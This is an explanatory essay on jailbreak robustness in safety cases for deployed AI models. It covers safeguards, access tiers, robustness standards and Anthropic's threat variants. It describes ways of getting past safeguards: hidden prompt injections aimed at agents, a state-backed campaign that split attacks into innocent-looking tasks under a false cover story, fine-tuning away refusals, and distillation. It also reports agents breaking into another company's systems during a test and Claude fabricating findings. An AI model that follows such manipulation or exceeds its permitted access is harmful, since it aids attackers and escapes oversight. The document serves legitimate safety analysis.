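# Jailbreak robustness in safety cases for deployed AI models

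## What is a safety case, and where does a jailbreak enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The method comes from industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965; it later spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, researchers have tried to apply it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies.

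Much of that work concerns misuse, where a person asks a model for help with something like a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and the model is able to help. Developers use safeguards to keep users from getting harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. How much a jailbreak matters to a safety case depends on the kind of argument the developer has made.

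### How the argument is built

A safety case starts with a claim too broad to test directly, for example that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer splits it into narrower claims, and splits those again, until each is specific enough for evidence to settle. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an example in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They begin with a threat model, which states who might cause harm and how. In this one, someone without technical expertise in the field uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim becomes that the model cannot raise this person to the level of the next actor up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". They cannot test this on real infrastructure, so they substitute capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The final, testable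 claim is that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline.

Each of these steps rests on an assumption. The challenges must resemble real attacks, the baseline must match what real apprentices can do, and the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues state these assumptions as separate claims and list "defeaters", ways a claim could fail despite the evidence. For example, a company under commercial pressure may pick tasks its model happens to be bad at. A jailbreak counts as a defeater for some claims but is irrelevant to others.

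A safety case makes a claim about a model in a particular deployment setting. A developer who offers a model through an API, an interface over which customers send requests to the developer's servers, can withdraw the model if the safety argument fails. Once the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) are public, the developer cannot recall copies, so Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in a case for an open model. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) add a time limit, the "deployment window", after which the developer has to make the case again. They also define "acceptably safe" as a probability of catastrophe below some threshold, for example 0.1%. Goemans and colleagues don't give a figure, because they think nobody can yet reliably link test results to such a probability and that stating one would suggest more rigour than there is.

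Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In safety engineering, a safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of particular decisions engineers made while building it, and the tests before release are one step among many. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly amount to the developer having looked for problems at release and found none. The criticism is persuasive for jailbreaks, because a small team's failure to find any in a few weeks is weak evidence about what thousands of strangers will find later. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, partly answers the criticism by treating a safety case as a continuing process that developers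 adapt when new jailbreaks appear. This does not answer the complaint about design, for instance that developers could change training so that the model has fewer dangerous capabilities to begin with.

### What a jailbreak does to each kind of argument

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes two safety cases against misuse. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harmful thing. In a *red-teamed* argument, the developer concedes that it can, but claims that safeguards keep attackers from the capability. The evidence for the second claim comes from red-teaming, in which people are paid or invited to try to break the safeguards. The paper also calls the red-teamed argument a "control" safety case, a term from the 2024 framework of Clymer and colleagues.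 That framework illustrates the difference with a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant (inability) or because he is in jail (control).

A sound inability argument holds under any jailbreak because it shows that the unguarded model, meaning the system without its safeguards, gives no useful help even though it answers every request. A jailbreak can do no more than remove those safeguards.

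This argument only works if the developer tested the model without its safeguards. A model with refusal training will do badly on questions about pathogens whether or not it knows the answers. If the developer mistakes those refusals for ignorance, the first good jailbreak will invalidate the argument. Shah and colleagues therefore want capability tests run on models without safeguards that suppress their abilities. In the 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues add that the model should still fail after testers have fine-tuned it, or trained it further on worked examples of the task.

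An inability argument can also fail, regardless of safeguards, if someone finds a better way to elicit the model's capabilities. Shah and colleagues cite work in which researchers used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to improve performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. To allow for this, the 2024 framework has the developer leave a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails on much easier versions of the task. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case for a widely deployed model as a list of capability "red lines" that the model does not cross, and warns that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

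An inability argument stops working once a model becomes capable of causing the harm in question. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers largely relied on this argument, openly or tacitly, for the systems of that time. Within months, that had begun to change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI as placing its models "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and notes that Anthropic had activated a stronger tier of safeguards for its latest release.

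After that point the developer needs a red-teamed argument, and a jailbreak would undermine its central premise. Shah and colleagues describe red-teaming as a search for false assumptions. The developer writes down why the safeguards suffice and identifies the assumptions behind that reasoning, for instance that monitoring will detect anyone asking about a certain stage of weapon-making. A red team then looks for cases that the monitoring misses. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the red team, Shah and colleagues would give the team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately loosened settings. They would also keep it separate from the people who built the safeguards.

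A successful jailbreak does not automatically invalidate a safety case. The developer has to judge whether the case still holds, which is hard. Red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach the dangerous capability, but Shah and colleagues concede that working out the overall risk from that measurement needs more research. The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues tries to fill this gap.

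A developer might also argue that the model won't help with misuse because it behaves well, even though it could help and nothing would prevent it. The 2024 framework calls this a trustworthiness argument. It is a poor foundation for a safety case about misuse, because the user is the adversary and partly controls how the model behaves. The framework uses the term "pushovers" for models that behave well when people devote few resources to jailbreaking them, but badly when people devote many. Testing resembles the first condition and public release the second, so good behaviour in testing doesn't show how the model will behave after release.

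Using a second AI system to monitor the first is of limited help, since a single jailbreak may mislead both. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could address this by showing that moderation stops users from experimenting long enough to find a jailbreak, and that jailbreaks found on open models do not carry over. But both claims are about safeguards and attackers, so a developer who relies on them is again making an argument that depends on red-teaming.

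### The usual safeguards

In the 2025 safety case, a hypothetical developer uses most of the safeguards below. The last row is based on Shah and colleagues, who say a monitor can examine past conversations, both the user's own and other people's. A classifier here is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones as they occur.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | Effect |
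|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model itself | The model learns to decline harmful requests |
| Input classifier | Each request, before the model receives it | Blocks the request and logs the incident |
| Output classifier | Request and answer together, before the user sees the answer | Blocks the answer and logs the incident |
| Identity checks | The person opening an account | Make it harder to come back after a ban |
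| Account bans | An account with repeated suspicious requests | Suspension, then a warning, then exclusion |
| Offline monitoring | Stored conversations | Finds misuse and jailbreaks that nothing blocked at the time |

Refusal training and classifiers respond to text, so an attacker may be able to defeat them with the right text. Bans and identity checks make jailbreaks harder to find, because the attacker may lose an account with each clumsy attempt, but they don't make any given jailbreak less effective. Offline monitoring happens too late to stop an answer the model has already given, but it can help shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working. For that, the developer also needs rapid response, which means finding jailbreaks in a deployed model and updating the safeguards to block them. The imaginary developer of 2025 pays outsiders a bounty for reported jailbreaks and retrains the model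 and its classifiers every 24 hours.

None of these measures is strong alone. Shah and colleagues point to evidence that refusal training has a relatively shallow effect on what a model learned earlier, and they recommend combining detection methods because these tend to fail in different places. Layering safeguards adds delay, requires more computation, and produces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. A developer could stop all misuse by refusing every request, but would then have no usable product.

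### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The 2025 safety case defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that rewrites any question so that the model responds as it would with no restrictions. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

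Narrow and universal jailbreaks differ in their evasion cost, the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan requires 60 answers. If each needs a new narrow jailbreak that takes five hours to find, the evasion cost is 300 hours, and the attacker risks a ban throughout. A universal jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find reduces the total to about 100 hours. More generally, if a narrow jailbreak takes $c$ hours per request and a universal one takes $C$ hours once, the universal one saves time when the attacker needs more than $C/c$ answers, which here is 20. Later attackers who copy the universal jailbreak spend almost no time.

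That reasoning assumes that an attacker needs many answers from the model to cause harm. If a few answers are enough, a narrow jailbreak may be all the attacker needs, and Clymer and colleagues accept that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify for such threats.

It is prudent to assume that someone can jailbreak nearly any model, not just those with a publicized jailbreak, like the one reported before the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make a model totally robust. They point to image classifiers, for which the equivalent problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of research and more than 9,000 papers. With text, it is unclear how anyone would even check that a model had become robust. A safety case could therefore hardly ever succeed if it required a model that no one can jailbreak. It can instead require that jailbreaks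 take substantial effort, are limited in breadth and are short-lived, all of which people can measure at least roughly.

Testers have begun to measure the first two. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model and each domain of harm. Where the testers found none, they give a statistical lower bound on what one would cost if it exists, which is more careful than calling the model secure. The safeguards varied greatly between companies and between domains, and some were broken quickly and cheaply. An attacker stopped by one model can therefore try another, and may get help there even if the first developer has a good argument about its own model.

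How long a jailbreak lasts matters because causing harm takes time. The 2025 safety case covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. A developer who fixes a jailbreak within a month may still be in time if such a person needs months of help from the model, but not if a universal jailbreak lets them cause large-scale harm in a few days.

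## What changes when people outside the developer can use the model?

A developer can restrict a model to its own staff, offer it to chosen partners, sell access to the public or publish the weights. Wider access gives more attackers a chance to try jailbreaks, and some forms also reduce the developer's control over safeguards. A safety case for one form of access therefore does not automatically cover another. The table lists the forms of access roughly from most developer control to least.

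| Access | Who the attacker may be | What the attacker can do | Safeguards that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | An insider, a thief with an employee's login, or a stranger whose text an agent reads | Use the unguarded model, misdirect an agent, copy the weights | Computer security, logs, limits on what agents can reach |
| Vetted partners | Someone who lied to get approval, or who stole a partner's login | Get harmful help, often without a jailbreak | Vetting, account security, monitoring |
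| Public chat and API | Anyone | Try jailbreaks from many accounts and share what works | Refusal training, classifiers, bans, offline monitoring, rapid response |
| Third-party clouds | Any customer of the cloud company | The same, often with less scrutiny | Refusal training and classifiers; bans and monitoring depend on what the developer can see |
| Fine-tuning | A customer who supplies training examples | Train the model out of refusing | Classifiers, filters on the examples, tests of the new model |
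| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Remove every safeguard in private | None that the developer controls |

### Staff-only use

Jailbreaks can matter even when only employees use a model and some of them already work with the unguarded version, because hostile input can still reach the model. For example, someone who steals a researcher's login gets whatever access the researcher had.

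Some attackers can manipulate a model without having a login. A developer's employees use its models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. An agent reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and the model receives this text along with the employee's instructions. If a stranger hides a command in the text, the model may follow it, and a classifier that checks only the employee's request won't detect the command. The developer can limit the damage by restricting which systems the agent can reach and by having a person approve risky actions.

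OpenAI tightened controls of this kind in 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. No hostile user was involved. OpenAI then paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company has rated "Critical" for hacking ability, needs safeguards during development as well as after release. OpenAI mainly worries here about the model acting without permission, but isolation and network limits would also restrain an agent that an outsider had hijacked.

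### The public

Once a model is public, anyone can search for jailbreaks for as long as they like, whereas a red team has a fixed size and an end date. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each person who tries has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of $n$ people finds one is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n.$$

For 300 testers that is about 26%, so the developer will probably find nothing. For 10,000 people it is more than 99.99%. The formula assumes that people search independently, but they build on each other's techniques, which probably helps them.

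Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to become less effective after release as the number of adversaries grows. The red team in their safety case therefore keeps working after release and uses black markets and social media as an attacker would.

One person's jailbreak can let everyone else get past the safeguards too, because people publish what they find. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards using several agents together. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company denies that his examples prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards.

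Anonymous accounts weaken bans, since a banned user can return under another name. Developers often know little about who their users are. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Attackers also learn from blocked requests. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. Customers should know which model they are getting, but attackers can also use the notice to learn which wording failed. Anthropic's own automated red-teaming uses blocks in a similar way. A program has 400 turns to complete a hacking task, and it rewinds or starts again whenever a safeguard blocks it.

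A block shows an attacker that the wording failed, but an answer that gets through may still be wrong, and a novice may not notice. In an earlier public challenge, Anthropic gave red-teamers a grader that scored their answers, which a novice trying to make a weapon would not have. On one question, the red-teamers needed at least 40 rounds of the grader's feedback.

### Clouds, fine-tuning and copies

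Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The classifiers may be the same there, but the developer may know less about the customer, and offline monitoring is impossible if nobody stores the conversations. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive cyber models on third-party platforms and for customers whose data it does not retain. Anthropic made storage mandatory and keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests.

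Anthropic's policy also requires the company to document that its safeguards meet the same standard in a partner's environment. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) mentions this, but the company keeps the documentation confidential, so outsiders cannot check that part of the argument.

Customers with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples. An attacker could weaken the model's refusal training by supplying examples in which it answers harmful requests. The developer still runs the model, so its classifiers still work, but the attacker might try to teach the model to answer in a code the classifiers can't decode. In 2025 Anthropic filtered customers' training data for harmful material and tested whether the resulting model had kept its safety training. It turned these checks off only in a few cases that involved company personnel and that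 it considered extremely low-risk.

An attacker can also use ordinary access to distill a model, which means collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. The new model may acquire some of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor or withdraw it. Fable 5 has a classifier that routes suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8.

### Open weights

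Once the weights are public, an attacker can run the model on private computers without any classifier, account or log. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer therefore needs to base the safety case on something other than resistance to jailbreaks.

One option is an inability argument. It has to hold for longer than it would for a model behind an API, because the developer can't withdraw the model when someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

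A developer can also argue that society can cope with the danger. Clymer and colleagues mention the claim that open models offset their risks by making society more resilient, but leave it out of their safety case. In cybersecurity, the claim would be that defenders use the model to find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its strongest hacking models through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. Anthropic has not published how serious these flaws were or what share the owners repaired, and it expects verification to become a bottleneck. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Defenders would not get this head start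 if the developer published the weights on the first day.

A developer might also argue that a model adds nothing to what attackers already have, but that argument depends heavily on the baseline. In its 2025 report, Anthropic counts the harm that capable AI adds over the tools attackers had in 2023, so a developer using that baseline can't defend its model by arguing that a rival's model is just as capable. In July 2026, when explaining Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic used current models as the baseline for one task. It aims to block Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. Under that rule, each capable open release reduces what other developers have to block.

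### Anthropic's seven threat variants

In the 2025 report, Anthropic argues that it had met its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) standard, which applies to models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument assumes that such a person needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic lists seven ways to get those answers and explains why it thinks the risk from each is low.

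| Variant | How the attacker gets help | Why Anthropic considers the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that an internet search turns up | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic expects to notice and fix them quickly |
| 2 | Finds a universal jailbreak alone | The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who is looking |
| 3 | Gets a secret universal jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Sellers and buyers would all have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it risks detection |
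| 4 | Becomes a trusted user, or steals the API key (the access code) of one | Anthropic vets and monitors trusted users, sets security requirements and watches for leaked keys |
| 5 | Steals the weights for private use | Security controls make theft very hard for most attackers |
| 6 | Uses a copy without safeguards that a thief has made widely available | The thief would also have to distribute it without Anthropic shutting it down |
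| 7 | Asks harmless-looking questions that add up to useful help | The classifiers are meant to catch these too |

Jailbreak robustness addresses variants 1 to 3. It doesn't protect against an attacker who steals the weights or uses a trusted user's account, because the classifiers don't screen that attacker's requests. The classifiers do screen harmless-looking questions, but it is hard to decide which of these they should block, and an attacker who asks only permitted questions doesn't need a jailbreak.

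Anthropic ranks the public jailbreak highest because it requires the least from the attacker. In 2025, public universal jailbreaks worked on most AI models that lacked classifiers of this kind, so anyone able to use a search engine could get sustained help. The other routes require a novice to outpace a community of jailbreakers, find a discreet seller, deceive a vetting team or benefit from a break-in.

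The ranking is convincing when the attacker is a novice, but less so when it is a government or a rich criminal group, which could employ its own jailbreakers and has a better chance of stealing the weights. Anthropic has since widened its concern to include well-resourced actors. When it launched Fable 5, it wrote that they might seek help with dangerous biological research, and it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

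The argument that jailbreaks won't stay secret also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and planned to check whether the black market paid more, which would give people a reason to sell jailbreaks instead of reporting them.

Anthropic also expected few people to look for jailbreaks, because its classifiers covered a small number of uses and anyone they blocked from legitimate work could apply for an exemption. This argument is weaker for Fable 5, because its classifiers block much ordinary security work and most biology, which gives more people a reason to look for jailbreaks.

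### The GTG-1002 campaign

Real attackers have already got a model to help them by making harmful work look harmless. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, published as *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

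The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security tools. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy received the whole plan.

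A human operator chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected logins and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also sometimes made things up, such as reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

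The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At the peak of the activity, Claude was carrying out several operations per second. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on earlier detection.

This jailbreak needed only a false story and a division of labour, so it didn't have to be universal in the strict sense. Testing whether a model refuses openly harmful questions would not reveal this weakness. The attack resembles variant 7, which Anthropic had four months earlier judged unlikely for weapons of mass destruction. Cybersecurity differs from that domain because a penetration tester and a spy may send the same request, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent.

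### Tiered access and vetting

In cybersecurity, readers often cannot tell from the text of a request whether the work is legitimate. Anthropic says in its July 2026 explanation that legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with what authorization. GTG-1002 lied about both, and Claude had no independent way to check. A developer can check users' identity and authorization outside the conversation, then apply different safeguards to different users.

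A developer can vary a model's safeguards by user, so that people get only the dangerous abilities their work calls for. For example, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, both using the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards.

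In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with another scheme into a single three-tier programme, which it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A Korean forum post, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), summarises the terms. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity and security checks. Individuals can apply for the defensive tier, but only organisations can get access for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Members must let Anthropic retain their data, and those in the defensive tier must stop using API keys by 15 December, which removes one thing a thief could steal.

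OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. When it announced Astra in September 2026, it limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), these included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. By November, only organisations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, could use Astra with fewer refusals. OpenAI requires separate approval for that tier and forbids members from reselling access or building it into products for their own customers. Even for approved members, the reduced refusals are off until someone switches them on.

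When access is tiered, the developer's safety case must show both that the public can't get past the safeguards and that the people who face fewer safeguards are not attackers and won't let attackers in. Anthropic's 2025 policy covers the second requirement by obliging the company to show that other controls give equivalent assurance before it relaxes safeguards for trusted users.

The second claim becomes harder to defend as the group grows. In April 2026, about 40 organisations were getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If each member independently has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in,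 again an invented figure, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 4% for 40 members and 86% for 2,000. This is a good reason to reserve the most dangerous features for a small top tier and to keep monitoring the people in it.

Developers have published much less evidence about vetting than about classifiers. Anthropic's 2025 report gives detailed red-teaming results for classifiers, but for vetting it describes the controls and states the company's belief that they work. A developer could test vetting by having a red team submit false applications for trusted access. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a similar test, in which a separate red team tries to evade the identity checks that stop banned users from returning.

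A developer can also restrict what people do with a model instead of checking who they are. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can use Mythos 5.2, a later version, through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. The safety case for these users depends on whether they can make the product do anything else, which a red team would again need to test.

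Some security researchers object that the limits put defenders in OpenAI's lower tier at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A safety case that counts only the harm a model might cause leaves out the attacks that better-equipped defenders would have stopped.

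## How robust must the safeguards be for the argument to succeed?

A safety case needs a standard for how often safeguards may fail, because measuring the failure rate doesn't show whether it is low enough. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind its suspension in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer might accept that risk if one answer is of little use, or if attackers lose their accounts long before the hundredth attempt, but not if one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

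### A limit on expected harm

The most direct standard is a numerical limit on risk, such as the 0.1% probability of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example in 2024. If the limit is on expected harm, the developer multiplies estimates of how many people will try to misuse the model, how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and how much damage a success would do. The developer releases the model only if the result is below the limit.

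Outsiders can compare such a number between companies, add it up over several models and weigh it against the benefits. The developer can also use it to decide when to stop adding safeguards, which matters because safeguards block harmless requests too. Words are easier to misunderstand, since two people may agree that an obstacle is "significant" while one imagines that it delays an attacker by a day and the other by a year.

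The inputs to this calculation are hard to find. In its 2025 report, Anthropic declined to set a precise target because nobody had yet established empirically that AI could help people build and use weapons of mass destruction. It thought that nobody could confidently state the probability of a catastrophe, or the expected damage, without solid real-world statistics. If a developer knows the number of attackers and their added chance of success only to within a factor of ten each, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. An estimate that uncertain can show whether the risk is within the limit only if it falls very far from the limit.

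Most other developers also avoid numerical limits. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI companies, developers mostly use capability thresholds for cyber risk. These thresholds determine when a developer needs safeguards, but not how robust the safeguards must be. Several refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, the added help a model gives an attacker. The Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift meets these descriptions.

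In February 2026, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports to "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But it often rates risk in words, at least for the danger that a model itself behaves harmfully. The August *Risk Report* (2026) uses phrases such as "somewhat likely" and "very unlikely". In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raised the rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". Readers can see that the rating rose, but not how close the risk is to a level Anthropic would refuse to accept.

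A developer can also set a number for something easier to measure than harm. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which it can check by counting days. Whether that is often enough to be dangerous depends on how attackers use the model. Anthropic thinks they need advice over weeks or months, but it acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan quickly and carry it out without further help. Someone with a few dozen questions ready could also ask them all on a single day when a jailbreak is available.

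### Significant obstacles on the likely paths

Anthropic's standard in 2025 came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the company had to show that its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic interpreted this to mean identifying the most likely paths by which AI could help people obtain and use weapons, and putting significant obstacles in those paths.

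One reason for this reading is that Anthropic made the commitment when universal jailbreaks were easy to find, and regarded the standard mainly as a promise to make them harder to find.

Anthropic rejected two stricter readings of the policy, one requiring it to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the other requiring safeguards that are 100% effective against the threats it had identified. It argued that the policy also provides for monitoring and rapid repair, which suggests that its drafters expected safeguards to fail sometimes. It added that the policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management, and that the downsides of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits and could take effort away from other safety work.

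This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a standard can require more than a significant obstacle without requiring a perfect safeguard. For instance, Anthropic could have required that a specified type of attacker, with a specified budget and time limit, almost always fail. It would still have had to guess how many attackers there are, but it could have used a red team to test whether the safeguards met the requirement.

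The policy also contained seven specific criteria, which add some of the missing detail.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it offered in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways to misuse the model catastrophically | A summary; the company keeps the details internal |
| Defence in depth | Build layers that each catch what earlier layers miss | Refusal training, classifiers, and ways of learning about jailbreaks that pass both |
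| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent and greatly harmful help | Red-teaming of earlier classifiers and tests of the release versions |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it would fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully helped an adversary | A response plan and an experiment in retraining classifiers |
| Monitoring | State in advance what evidence would show that risk is within the accepted range | A list of developments to watch and a review at least once a year |
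| Trusted users | Set criteria for relaxing safeguards and show that other controls are equivalent | Vetting and access controls |
| Third-party environments | Document that models meet the criteria on partners' platforms | Internal documents only |

The red-teaming criterion is stricter than Anthropic's general reading. It requires that realistic attackers be highly unlikely to succeed consistently, whereas an obstacle can be significant even if a patient attacker has a 50% chance of getting past it.

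The company's answer to the monitoring criterion is weaker. Anthropic would watch for public jailbreaks, black-market sales, leaked logins and changes in its threat model, among other things. If it learned of a change that seriously weakened its argument, a designated executive would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. But Anthropic doesn't say what level of most of these signs would make the risk unacceptable, though its forecast about days with a public jailbreak comes closest to setting one. It also describes its possible responses as examples, not commitments.

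A standard based on likely paths directs effort to where a developer expects most of the harm, but it leaves some threats less well covered. Anthropic admits that its protection is lower against attackers who need only a little help, or who pursue these weapons in ways it has not focused on. The argument therefore depends on the developer ranking threats correctly, and outsiders can't fully check the ranking while the details stay internal.

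### Comparison with what attackers already have

Developers can also judge safeguards by how much a jailbroken model would add to the tools attackers already have. If a jailbreak produces only what a search engine would, blocking it prevents no harm and may inconvenience honest users. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that tests frontier models, applies the same reasoning to the theft of model weights. Its imaginary developer needs robust protection for its weights only if the model is at least as capable as some model that anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal a weaker one.

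The result depends on the date of the comparison. The red-teaming criterion in Anthropic's old policy compares the model with "other available tools", which could include a rival's latest release. Anthropic's 2025 report uses a fixed 2023 baseline, which is stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

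By contrast, Anthropic's July 2026 rule on which software flaws Fable 5 may find has a moving baseline, because the comparison is with current models. The baseline for Amazon's cyber threshold also moves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, that threshold concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

A moving baseline can let the accepted risk rise step by step. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a probability $p_0$ of success with the tools of 2023, and that each new model may raise this by a tenth over the best model available at the time. After $n$ releases that each use the full allowance, the probability is

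$$p_n = p_0 \times 1.1^n.$$

After eight releases it has more than doubled, even though every developer has followed the rule. With a fixed 2023 baseline, none of the eight releases could raise it above $1.1\,p_0$.

The increase happens only if attackers can actually get the extra help, so a developer should compare its model with what people can extract from rival products, not with what those products could do without safeguards. If a rival's model can write dangerous code but its classifiers reliably prevent this, attackers don't yet have that ability. A developer that assumes they do will make its own safeguards too weak and may be the first to give attackers that ability.

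According to the Anthropic system card, the company had loosened its limits on Fable by September 2026, allowing everyone to use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. This is what one would expect from a rising baseline, but it doesn't prove that competition caused the change, since defenders also need to find flaws. But in the same release, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its classifiers because Fable 5.1 had stronger hacking abilities, and accepted that they would block some harmless work.

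A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. If an attacker can already get nearly all the same answers from an open model, Fable's refusal to give them protects almost nobody, even if the harm looks large compared with a 2023 baseline. It seems best for a developer to publish comparisons with both a fixed year and current tools. The first would show how far the total risk has risen, and the second would show what the developer's own safeguards can still prevent.

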